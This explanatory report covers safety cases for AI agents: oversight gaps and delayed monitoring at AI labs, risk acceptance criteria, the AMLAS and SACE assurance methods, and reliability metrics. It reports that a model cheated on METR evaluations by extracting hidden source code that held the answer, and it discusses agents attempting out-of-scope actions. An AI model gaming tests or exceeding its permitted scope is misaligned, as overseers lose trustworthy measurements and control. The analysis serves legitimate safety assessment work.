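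The search found four kinds of action for which no public document named a responsible person or team: keeping the agents' access policy up to date, assessing catastrophic risk and summarizing it each quarter, pausing or restricting a model, and reporting incidents to the regulator. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires the risk assessments, the summaries and the incident reports. The documents named an executive who could approve temporary internal use of a model before its full audit, but nobody who could withdraw it. Carlucci and colleagues stress that the companies may have assigned these jobs without saying so.

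OpenAI and Anthropic have both described reviewing agent sessions after they end, so a warning may arrive when the new code is already in use. OpenAI has reported that it monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with review about 30 minutes after the agent finishes. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds could take another 180 in half an hour. Anthropic has described a process in which people read roughly thirty summaries a week. People normally review code before it enters the shared codebase, but they also read the agent's explanation of its changes, so they may check what the agent says it intended more than the code itself.

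Controls may also weaken gradually as staff grant exceptions to the rules, delete alerts that have never caught anything and keep the same number of reviewers while the agents produce more code. Each decision may be sensible, but together they reduce the safety margin. A new model can have the same effect immediately if the monitors are still tuned to the old model's behaviour.

These findings are hypotheses about real companies. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data, so they could not tell whether any of the problems had occurred, and they declined to rank the hazards by likelihood or severity. A language model drafted about 250 scenarios for the fourth step, and another instance of the model sorted them into broader types. The researchers checked the drafts but warn that using the model may have skewed the selection. Other analysts might also have drawn the control structure differently.

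The method still produces constraints that a safety case can use. One requires that overseers be able to detect and stop a safety-relevant action before the agent completes it. Another requires the company to slow the agent down or hold back its output if the overseers can't do this. A developer could turn these constraints into claims and check them against timestamps in its logs. The analysis doesn't cover how often a late intervention would be acceptable, which is a separate decision.

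### Choosing an acceptance criterion

An acceptance criterion is a level of risk, set in advance, that a system must not exceed. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as intolerable. It treats a yearly risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, the company must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

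This rule can require a safeguard that costs more than the losses it prevents. Suppose having a manager approve every order above £20,000 would cost the purchasing company £12,000 a year in staff time and prevent an expected £10,000 of bad orders. The rule would require the approvals, because £12,000 is not grossly more than £10,000. (In law the rule concerns harm to people, so a company would only be borrowing it for financial losses.) For an agent, the £10,000 is hard to estimate, because somebody has to know how often the agent makes a bad order and how many of those the manager would catch.

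A simpler criterion is that the system should do no worse than a competent human. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Road accident statistics provide a human baseline for driving, but few companies record how often their clerks order from the wrong supplier. An agent with a lower error rate than a human can also do more harm if it does more work. A clerk who places 20 orders a day and gets 1% wrong makes one mistake every five days on average, while an agent that places 200 a day and gets 0.5% wrong makes one every day. Copies of the same agent may also all make the same mistake at once, which is less likely with clerks.

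Regulators' guidance for large civil aeroplanes sets an average probability below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition. The figure came from a rough calculation. Serious accidents had occurred about once per million flight hours, and about a tenth were due to failures in the aircraft's systems, which gives one per ten million hours. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided this rate equally among them. They also require that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

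IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sets targets for individual safety functions, such as shutting down an overheating boiler. It defines four safety integrity levels, using the probability that a function fails when needed if it has to act no more than once a year, and the rate of dangerous failures per hour if it has to act more often or all the time.

| Safety integrity level | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure on demand | High demand or continuous: average dangerous failures per hour |
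|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

An agent's safeguards can easily be rated on the wrong scale. Suppose a filter blocks orders to unapproved suppliers but misses one in 1,000 of them. That would meet the level 2 target on the low-demand scale, but that scale applies only to safeguards needed no more than once a year. If the agent attempts five such orders a day, the filter will let one through every 200 days on average. That is about 2 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, some 20 times the limit even for level 1 on the correct scale.

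For software, aviation regulators and IEC 61508 mostly prescribe how carefully developers must specify, write and check the code, with stricter requirements for more critical functions. Neither requires developers to demonstrate these rates through software testing alone. A company that adopts 10⁻⁹ as a target for a learned component is therefore using the number without the engineering practices that normally support it.

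A company can also plan for the worst case. Admiral Rickover, who founded the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, told Congress in 1979 that the programme based its designs on "the worst credible set of circumstances" rather than average conditions. *Argue about Risk Management Speed, not p(doom)* (2026) quotes him with approval. For the purchasing company, this would mean capping the total value of daily orders at an amount it could afford to lose if every order were fraudulent.

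Who sets the criterion for acceptable risk depends on the field. In aviation, regulators set it. Under IEC 61508, companies usually work out the safety integrity level they need from a tolerable risk that they or their industry have set. For the most capable general-purpose AI models, the EU's code of practice leaves the judgement to the provider. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the provider must use risk tiers linked to the model's capabilities and add a safety margin for uncertainty. A provider that finds the risk unacceptable must restrict the model or not deploy it. Because these tiers are based on what a model could do, they don't measure how often harm may occur.

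Letting the company set the acceptable risk makes sense when it bears the loss itself, as it mostly does with a bad purchase, but less sense when the public bears the loss, because the company is then deciding how much risk other people should accept.

Few organizations that deploy agents publicly state a criterion for acceptable risk, partly because they lack data. Carlucci and colleagues point out that there is no record of catastrophic losses of control from which to estimate a rate, and no established risk-management standard for general-purpose AI. Lack of data is a weaker excuse for everyday agents, whose owners can count wrong orders or deleted files. Companies may also avoid stating a number because customers and courts could hold them to it, and in most industries no regulator requires one.

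The purchasing company could still write a one-sentence criterion that allows at most one order a year to a supplier not on the live register, and never more than £100,000 of orders in a day. Its auditors could check both limits against the order records.

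## Methods for gathering evidence during development

Once a company has decided how much risk is acceptable, it needs evidence that its agent stays within that limit. It has to gather some of this evidence during development, because testing the finished system may not reveal how the developers chose the training data or why they preferred one model to another. Researchers at the University of York have written detailed procedures for collecting such evidence. They designed the procedures for systems such as cars and medical devices, so they fit some parts of a language-model agent much better than others.

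### Assuring a learned component

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the assurance of a learned component into six stages. Engineers work through the stages alongside development and return to an earlier one when a later one reveals a problem. At the end of each stage, they write a fragment of the safety case by filling in a ready-made pattern in Goal Structuring Notation.

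| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | What the engineers argue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | The safety requirements that fall to the component | The component satisfies these requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Safety requirements | The component's requirements | Measurable requirements for the model; results of validating them | The measurable requirements are a valid translation, and the model satisfies them |
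| 3. Data | The measurable requirements | Data requirements; three data sets; a log of how the team produced them; validation results | The data are sufficient for developing and verifying the model |
| 4. Learning | The measurable requirements; development data; internal test data | A model; a log of development decisions; internal test results | The team developed the model in a way that lets it meet the requirements |
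| 5. Verification | The model; the measurable requirements; verification data hidden from the developers | Verification results | The model satisfies each requirement |
| 6. Deployment | The verified model; the hardware and software that will run it | Results of integration tests | The component still satisfies its safety requirements inside the system |

In Hawkins and colleagues' example, a component in a car must identify, from 50 metres away, pedestrians on or close to a crossing "in their correct position". Engineers can't test a model against that phrase, so they turn it into numerical performance requirements. The model might have to place a specified feature within 5 pixels of its true position and detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Robustness requirements add that the model must do this in any expected lighting and whatever the person's pose.

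The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Complete data is usually unattainable. A system that recognizes 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction faces 16,856 combinations, so engineers have to find the gaps and argue that they don't matter. Accuracy depends heavily on the labels. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal scans in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when the three specialists who labelled the scans settled their disagreements instead of taking a majority vote. A good overall score can mask poor balance, as with a DeepMind model for kidney failure, where 93.6% of the training data came from men.

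Verification data come from people who are trying to make the model fail. The developers must not see these data, because they could train the model to handle the particular examples without fixing the general weakness.

Gathering evidence this way takes a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to the pedestrian detector of an emergency braking system and reports that the process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence for that single component.

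An example from Habli and colleagues suggests that the work can be worthwhile. A model had learned to recommend doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Sudden changes of dose can cause serious harm, and the model recommended a large change in 35% of cases, whereas clinicians had made large changes in 3% of the same cases. The team added a penalty for large changes to the training objective and gave the model information about the relative change in dose. After retraining, the figure fell to 8%. Feakins and colleagues want safety cases to cite this kind of engineering decision. The evidence is limited, though, because the team measured the same behaviour it had penalized, and the retrained model still recommended large changes nearly three times as often as clinicians had made them.

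The AMLAS argument also depends on an explicit assumption that the component has received the right safety requirements, and the evidence for that assumption has to come from the safety case for the whole system.

### Assuring the whole system

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues, 2022) provides an eight-stage method for assuring the whole system. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues issued version 1.1 in July 2026. The University of York's *New system-level guidance on assuring the safety of autonomous systems published* explains the need for such guidance with the example of an AI tool in healthcare, which becomes part of a care pathway involving many staff.

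The top claim in a SACE argument is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Engineers define the operating context and look for hazardous scenarios within it. They then write safety requirements and limits on operation, which together form the "safe operating concept", and break these down through successive levels of the design. They use AMLAS for any requirement assigned to a learned component.

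Habli and colleagues illustrate the step from hazards to requirements with a satellite that detects wildfires. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire. To control it, the system must identify 95% of the active wildfires that its instrument captures, locate each within 200 metres and alert the services within three hours of the fire starting. Another hazard is that firefighters go to a fire that doesn't exist, so false alarms must not exceed the existing service's average of 52 a month. The onboard neural network can't meet all these requirements alone. If the satellite doesn't pass over the area until four hours after a fire starts, the system will miss the three-hour deadline even if the network is perfect.

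Engineers must also argue that the system remains sufficiently safe outside its defined operating context. An agent can do harm by stopping halfway through a task, even though stopping is the obvious response to an unfamiliar situation. For example, a purchasing agent might cancel a hospital's order for surgical gloves and then find that the replacement supplier wants to negotiate a contract, which is outside the agent's domain. If the agent stops there, the hospital may run out of gloves. A safer design would make the agent secure the replacement before cancelling the original order.

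*Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes SACE as a method for "complex but known" domains. SACE therefore suits the purchasing agent better than a general coding agent, whose operating context may be too vague to tell when the agent has left it.

### Adding ethical and social claims

Habli and colleagues' BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument adds an ethical argument that rests on the system's safety argument, which in turn rests on arguments about its models. The top claim is that the benefits, the remaining risks and any constraints on human autonomy are fairly distributed among the people affected. Supporting arguments cover whether the system does good, avoids unjustified harm and respects autonomy. For a single-purpose model, engineers use AMLAS. For a general-purpose model, they argue for each dangerous capability either that it can't cause an unacceptable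 outcome or that controls reduce the risk. An agent that uses a general-purpose model for one job may need both approaches.

One example is a robot that helps people get dressed at home. It has to monitor its users while they are undressed, and a support team can check on the system remotely. Closer monitoring might prevent an injury but would also invade the user's privacy, and a case that dealt only with safety would not account for that harm.

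Checking an ethical claim can also reveal problems that don't show up in a total. The airline in the earlier example limited its losses from wrong refunds to £4,000 a month. It could stay within that limit and still treat passengers writing in a second language badly, if most of the mistakes affected them. To support a claim of fairness, it would have to compare error rates between groups.

Such claims are hard to support with evidence because, as Habli and colleagues acknowledge, few practical methods exist for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements. A company might also cite a system's benefits to excuse a risk that it could have removed cheaply. Habli and colleagues keep the safety argument in a separate module, which at least makes this easier to notice.

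### An agent built on a purchased model

Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. The airline's refund agent is a fairly good match because its model mostly classifies chats by the reason for a refund. But the airline can carry out only some of AMLAS's stages because it bought the model.

It can do the scoping itself. The payment service controls who receives money, and the restricted lookup tool protects other passengers' data, so only the reason depends on the model.

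The airline can write measurable requirements too. If a wrong reason costs £80 on average and the airline limits these losses to £4,000 a month, it can accept 50 errors a month, or 0.25% of 20,000 requests. A robustness requirement could set the same maximum error rate for misspelt messages and for each language passengers use.

The data and learning stages depend largely on the vendor, which chose the training data and knows why it trained the model as it did. The airline can apply these stages only to its instructions, any example chats in them and its choice of model. For example, it could compare several models on the same labelled chats and log the reason for every change to the instructions. The vendor's published documentation may supply some of the missing evidence, but it is unlikely to cover airline refunds.

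The airline can do most of the verification. People who didn't write the instructions can collect and label recent chats that cannot have been in the model's training data. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor receives all the test chats, so the airline needs it to promise not to train on them. Otherwise, the next version's training data may include the test.

The airline can also test the agent together with its tools, but the results may no longer apply once the model changes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that vendors may update a model without notice. The airline can ask the vendor for a fixed version or repeat the tests after each update.

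In AMLAS, verification results are direct evidence that the model meets its requirements, while the arguments about data and learning help readers judge how far to trust those results. Without the vendor's evidence, the airline can still report that the model passed its tests, but it has less reason to expect good behaviour in chats unlike the ones it tested. More varied tests would help, but it might help more to rely less on the model, for instance by having a clerk approve any refund above £300.

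For agents with open-ended tasks, problems arise earlier, at the requirements stage, because engineers cannot fully specify what people implicitly want from a complex function. Hawkins and colleagues call this the "semantic gap."

### A template for cases without a right answer

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and built a set of reusable parts for AI safety cases. They distinguish three broad types of claim, illustrated here with the refund agent:

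- An assertion-based claim is that the system is safe, or at least as safe as something else. The agent might make no more mistakes than call-centre staff.
- A constrained claim holds only under stated conditions, such as text chats in English.
- A capability-based claim rests on something the system can't or won't do. The agent might be unable to open a booking without the passenger's code.

Capability-based claims need particular care because Lee and colleagues include in them limits that come from the model itself, such as its training to refuse certain requests. They classify the reasoning from such limits to safety as deductive. But the evidence that a model refuses usually comes from tests, which have the weakness that the airline's outside testers exposed.

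Safety case arguments fall into six types. An author can argue that layers of safeguards work together, that the system is no worse than a comparator, that the estimated risk is below a threshold, that engineers have found and removed the cause of a past failure, that the system lacks a dangerous capability, or that it follows a recognized standard. The evidence falls into seven families: tests and user studies, benchmark comparisons, risk models, expert judgement, formal proofs, operational records, and studies of the model's internal mechanisms. The categories overlap deliberately because they are meant to help authors combine reasoning and evidence rather than sort every case neatly.

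Lee and colleagues work through one template for a government pilot that evaluates bids for public contracts. Two people normally score each bid independently. In the pilot, OpenAI's GPT-4o replaces one of them, using the bid and the scoring criteria in its prompt. No bid has a definitively correct score, so the template relies on comparison:

1. The author claims that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one.
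2. The author chooses a comparator, here two human reviewers, and a measure, here how often the reviewers' decisions are inconsistent.
3. Both processes score the same cases, and the author calculates the marginal risk, *R*(AI + human) − *R*(human + human).
4. The author checks, at a stated level of confidence, that the difference is no larger than a margin set in advance.

On 200 synthetic bids, inconsistency averaged 2.8% with the AI and 3.0% without it, a marginal risk of −0.2 percentage points. The acceptance threshold was 5%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the government can safely adopt the AI-based process.

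That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. In the final step, they compare the threshold with the 2.8% rate instead of with the difference between the two processes. By that test, the AI could have raised inconsistency from 3.0% to 4.9% and still passed, even though the claim is that the new process is no worse. The sample is also small. If the percentages are simply shares of the 200 cases, the results don't rule out a true rate slightly above 5% at the usual 95% confidence level. (An average over several scores per case would need a different calculation.)

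A bigger problem is that the human reviewer and GPT-4o can agree on the wrong bid, for example if both favour polished writing over value for money. Synthetic cases may also leave out bidders who write their documents to manipulate the model. The template does make these weaknesses easier to find, because the author has to state the comparator, the measure and the margin. Researchers could follow up by planting known defects in bids and counting how many each process misses.

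### What a large customer can demand

A customer as large as the US Department of Defense (DoD) can insist on evidence that the airline would struggle to get. In Manual 5000.101, DoD (2024) directs its test organizations to help shape contracts so that they can obtain the developer's training data, the model's architecture and trained parameters, and details of the training method. Testers should receive enough to evaluate the developer's own performance results.

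The manual separates four kinds of data. Developers use training data to fit the model and validation data to tune it. They share a third set with the testers so that both measure the model consistently. Testers withhold the fourth, the independent test set, from developers, and it has no examples in common with the others. It should represent real operations, include unfamiliar situations and faulty inputs, and grow over time. If a model scores well on the shared set and badly on the withheld one, the developer may have fitted it too closely to the shared examples.

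The manual also warns that training repeatedly on the same data can produce different models, so test plans must identify the testing needed when a model is retrained. Programme managers must set criteria for further testing after the system enters service, and test plans must list the measures to re-evaluate when sensors, data feeds or threats change. Testers also examine whether users can predict the system's actions, including when it performs outside its expected range.

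DoD testers assess whether a system is effective and suitable for its mission and, where relevant, survivable and lethal. The assessment includes system safety, but DoD's manual doesn't require a safety case, so someone would still have to build a safety argument from the results.

The manual focuses on supervised learning, as AMLAS does. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature, so it did not cover agents built on language models when it took effect in December 2024.

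## Metrics for how an agent behaves

Testers usually report an AI agent's mean success rate, the share of test tasks it completes. But two agents with the same rate can need very different safeguards.

### Success on every attempt

Suppose the airline compares two refund agents that both succeed on 90% of requests. Agent A has a 90% chance of success on every request. Agent B always succeeds on 90% of requests and always fails on the other 10%, which all involve tickets bought with two cards. The airline can prevent B's failures by sending those tickets to a clerk. It can't do this for A, because any request might fail.

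*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed a metric, pass^k, that distinguishes the two agents. It is the probability that an agent succeeds on all *k* independent attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. For *k* = 8, agent A scores 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, and agent B scores 0.90.

The similarly named pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. It reverses the ranking, since A scores almost 1 and B still scores 0.90. This metric suits a programmer who can generate eight versions of a program and keep one that passes the tests. It doesn't suit an airline using an agent to issue refunds, because the agent has to get each refund right on the first attempt.

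To estimate pass^k, testers run each task *n* times, count the successes *c*, and work out what share of the possible groups of *k* runs contain only successes:

pass^k = mean over tasks of C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. For *k* = 8, nine successes in ten runs give 9/45, or 0.2, and ten successes give 1. One unlucky run can therefore change a task's estimate enormously, so testers need many tasks or many runs. *CAST* (2026), which presents a training method for tool-using agents, still evaluates them with this metric.

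Real agents fall somewhere between A and B. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, but had a pass^8 of only about 25%. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%, so it must have succeeded nearly every time on some tasks.

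Consistency makes failures easier for both the airline and attackers to find. A fraudster who discovers a request that agent B always gets wrong can repeat it until somebody notices. pass^k also counts a polite refusal and a payment to the wrong person as the same failure, so a safety case needs other metrics too.

### The Princeton reliability metrics

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) presents twelve metrics developed at Princeton University. They cover four concerns taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: whether a system behaves consistently, withstands disturbances, fails predictably and limits the harm when it fails. Every score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

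| Dimension | Metric | Score | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Mean over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeed | Repeat every task |
| | Mix of actions | 1 − average difference between pairs of runs | Compare how often each type of action occurs |
| | Order of actions | 1 − average edit distance between pairs of runs | Compare the sequences of actions |
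| | Resources | exp(−average coefficient of variation) | Record cost, time and tool calls |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with faults ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 | Make some tool calls fail |
| | Environment | The same ratio for changed formats | Rename fields, change date formats |
| | Prompt | The same ratio for reworded requests | Paraphrase each request |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between confidence and success rate | Group tasks by the agent's stated confidence |
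| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had higher confidence | Compare confidence across tasks |
| | Brier score | 1 − mean of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is confidence and *y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure | Use the same data |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation | Have a language model check each record |
| | Harm | 1 − average severity of the tasks with violations | Have a language model rate the errors |

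Outcome consistency is 0.64 for agent A, because (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. It is 1 for agent B, whose *p* is always either 0 or 1. An agent that always fails also scores 1. With only a few runs per task, the formula makes agents look more consistent than they are: over five runs, agent A would average about 0.71, and an agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0. (Readers found a mistake in this calculation in an earlier preprint, so older summaries may give a different version.)

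The two metrics for actions can give very different scores for the same pair of runs. Suppose the refund agent checks a passenger's identity, opens the booking and requests the refund. On another run, it opens the booking before checking the identity. Both runs have the same mix of actions, so the mix metric gives 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits out of three steps, so the order metric gives only 0.33. The order matters because in the second run the agent opens somebody's booking without knowing who is asking.

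Resource consistency uses the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If the standard deviation of an agent's costs is half their mean, the agent scores exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. This metric is mostly useful for budgeting, although a sudden rise in tool calls might also signal trouble.

The robustness ratios compare total accuracy, which can hide changes in individual tasks. If rewording the requests makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to pass and pass ten it used to fail, its robustness is still a perfect 1. A safety team should also count the tasks whose outcome changed.

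Calibration measures whether an agent's confidence matches its success rate. A calibrated agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. If an agent handles 90% of refunds correctly and reports 90% confidence on every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a clerk choose which refunds to check.

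The Brier score rewards both properties, but it also depends on accuracy. Agent A, which always reports 90%, would score 0.91, while an agent with 60% accuracy that always reported 60% would score 0.76, even though neither can identify its own failures. Rabanser and colleagues present their metrics as independent of raw accuracy, yet they use the Brier score alone to represent predictability in the overall reliability score, which is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. When calculating consistency, they first combine the two action metrics so that actions aren't counted twice.

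### What the experiment found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. The second was τ-bench, from which they used 26 airline tasks where an agent changes bookings or issues refunds for a simulated customer.

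Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero where the model allowed it. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each request with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. In a separate test, each tool call had a 20% chance of triggering a simulated fault, such as a timeout. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

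Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, although accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. This may be because τ-bench allows only a few kinds of action, while GAIA tasks involve the open web.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. This may be because a larger model can solve a task in more ways and uses different ones in different runs. The agents mostly took the same kinds of action in each run, but the order varied. This is a reason to have the software enforce the order when a safety case relies on an identity check happening first.

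Most models scored close to 1 on robustness to faults and changed formats, but the fault test may have been too easy. In the published pseudocode, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70% in turn. After three retries, 10.5% of triggered faults would remain, so about 2% of calls would return an error to the agent. An agent that made ten calls would receive no errors in about four out of five runs.

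Rewording the request caused more problems than technical faults did, especially on GAIA. An agent that reads a question slightly differently can start with a different web search, and its later steps build on the mistake. On τ-bench, most of the leading models handled rewording well, perhaps because they had few actions to choose from.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Anthropic's Claude models. But on τ-bench all the agents remained severely overconfident, and only the newer Claude models showed a modest improvement. For most models, keeping only the highest-confidence answers worked no better there than keeping answers at random, though Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better. This is a problem for an airline that hopes to send only the agent's doubtful cases to a clerk, because τ-bench resembles its situation more closely than GAIA does. The agents also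 rated their confidence after finishing the task, when a refund agent would already have paid the money.

The most recent models broke the airline's rules less often than the older ones, and severe violations were rare. Charging or refunding the wrong amount was the most common violation across all the models. Each model did 26 normal τ-bench tasks five times, and these 130 runs are too few to show that severe violations are rare enough for a large airline. The researchers also used only one software setup for each benchmark, and another might have given different results.

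### A safety score of 0.99

Rabanser and colleagues combine their two safety metrics into one score:

safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score).

Despite its name, the harm score is higher when an agent does less harm. For each task in which the agent breaks a rule, the worst violation gets a severity weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The score is 1 minus the average of these weights. The formula for safety therefore multiplies the probability of a violation by its average severity, much as the UK Ministry of Defence defines risk.

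An agent that causes maximal harm in 1% of tasks and otherwise follows the rules has a compliance of 0.99 and a harm score of 0, so its safety is 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. If it ran 20,000 tasks a month, it would cause maximal harm 200 times a month.

Averaging can make the problem even harder to see. If the agent scores 0.80 on each of the other three dimensions, including safety in the average raises its overall score to 0.8475. An agent that never broke a rule would score 0.85, so 200 disasters a month would lower the score by only 0.0025. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the average. They argue that severe harm is concentrated in rare cases and that organizations should treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard limit.

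Keeping safety separate solves only part of the problem, because the safety score is itself an average. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks has a compliance score of 0.96 and a harm score of 0.75, so its safety score is also 0.99. The airline might accept 800 minor violations a month, such as badly worded notices, but not 200 large thefts.

The severity weights are also quite close together. The judging model's instructions place disclosures of personal data at 6 to 8 on a ten-point scale, which becomes a weight of 0.5. A merely wrong answer gets 0.25, so two wrong answers count as much as one disclosure. For its safety case, the airline would do better to count violations at each level of severity and convert them into pounds or disclosures, the units of its acceptance criteria.

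### Time horizons as a measure of reliability

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of the tasks that agents can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task at which an agent succeeds with a given probability. Task length is how long a human expert needs, not how long the agent takes. METR has agents attempt each task six times, and most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from task length, and uses the curve to find the lengths at which that chance is 50% and 80%.

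Requiring more reliability greatly shortens the horizon. In February 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours for 50% success and about one hour for 80%. Extending the same curve to 99% gives about nine seconds. That figure is too far outside the data to take literally, but it illustrates that a 50% horizon is a poor measure of dependable performance. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, but they could still be very short.

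The estimates for long tasks are also uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons, and the estimates fell by up to 20%. The Decoder notes that only five of the 228 tasks in the test suite were designed to take 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

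The way METR scores cheating can matter even more. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than it had in any other public model tested with the same standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The 50% horizon depended on what METR did with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
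|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. For a safety case, the cheating itself is the more important result. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable when measuring what a model can do honestly, but it gives a model that tries and fails the same score as one that breaks into the scoring system, so a safety team would want to see the cheating rate separately.

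METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, says that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months. The Newsroom America and Faisal articles are second-hand accounts.

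The update also included tasks that call for judgement, and models did much worse on these. METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizons also overstate performance on ordinary work. He points to OpenAI's data on real tasks inside the company, where the 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

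Critics also question METR's tasks. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR can score all of them automatically and that few penalize errors. A real refund agent can't undo a payment and try again. *Beyond pass@1* adds that a 50% horizon doesn't distinguish an agent that always succeeds on half the tasks from one that succeeds half the time on every task. METR has partly answered this. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

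For the airline, a time horizon is mainly useful in hazard analysis. An agent that can complete a day's worth of programming could also do complicated things that nobody asked for. But an agent that meets an 80% standard fails one task in five, and the airline can accept wrong refunds on only 0.25% of requests, so the airline needs a separate measurement on its own tasks.

### Measuring whether an agent stays in scope

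An agent can complete a task successfully through a dangerous process that the result doesn't reveal. In one example from Rabanser and colleagues, a caller volunteers a booking reference, and the agent changes the booking without checking the caller's identity. The caller is the passenger, so nobody is harmed, but anyone who guessed a reference could get a booking changed the same way.

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of research on agents, therefore recommend measuring the process as well as the outcome. Their examples include how often an agent violates its constraints, how complete its records are and how often attacks on it succeed. They also suggest using such metrics as conditions for release. For the refund agent, the airline could measure:

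- **Completed violations:** the share of sessions in which the agent does something outside its permitted scope.
- **Attempted violations:** the share of sessions in which it tries to, whether or not other software stops it.
- **Trace completeness:** the share of the agent's actions that appear in its own record.
- **Attack success:** the share of attacks that lead the agent to break a rule.

Attempted violations can matter even when none succeed. Suppose the agent tries to open another passenger's booking in 12 of 2,000 test sessions, and the restricted lookup tool blocks every attempt. The rate of completed violations is zero, so an airline that records only those would get no warning from the 0.6% rate of attempts. If it later relaxes the tool so that families can manage their bookings together, the agent could wrongly open up to 120 bookings a month at 20,000 requests.

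Measuring trace completeness requires an independent source, because an agent's record can't show what is missing from it. For example, if the payment service and booking database log 8,000 calls from the agent and the agent's record contains 7,600 of them, the trace is 95% complete. A review of that record could miss violations in the other 400 calls.

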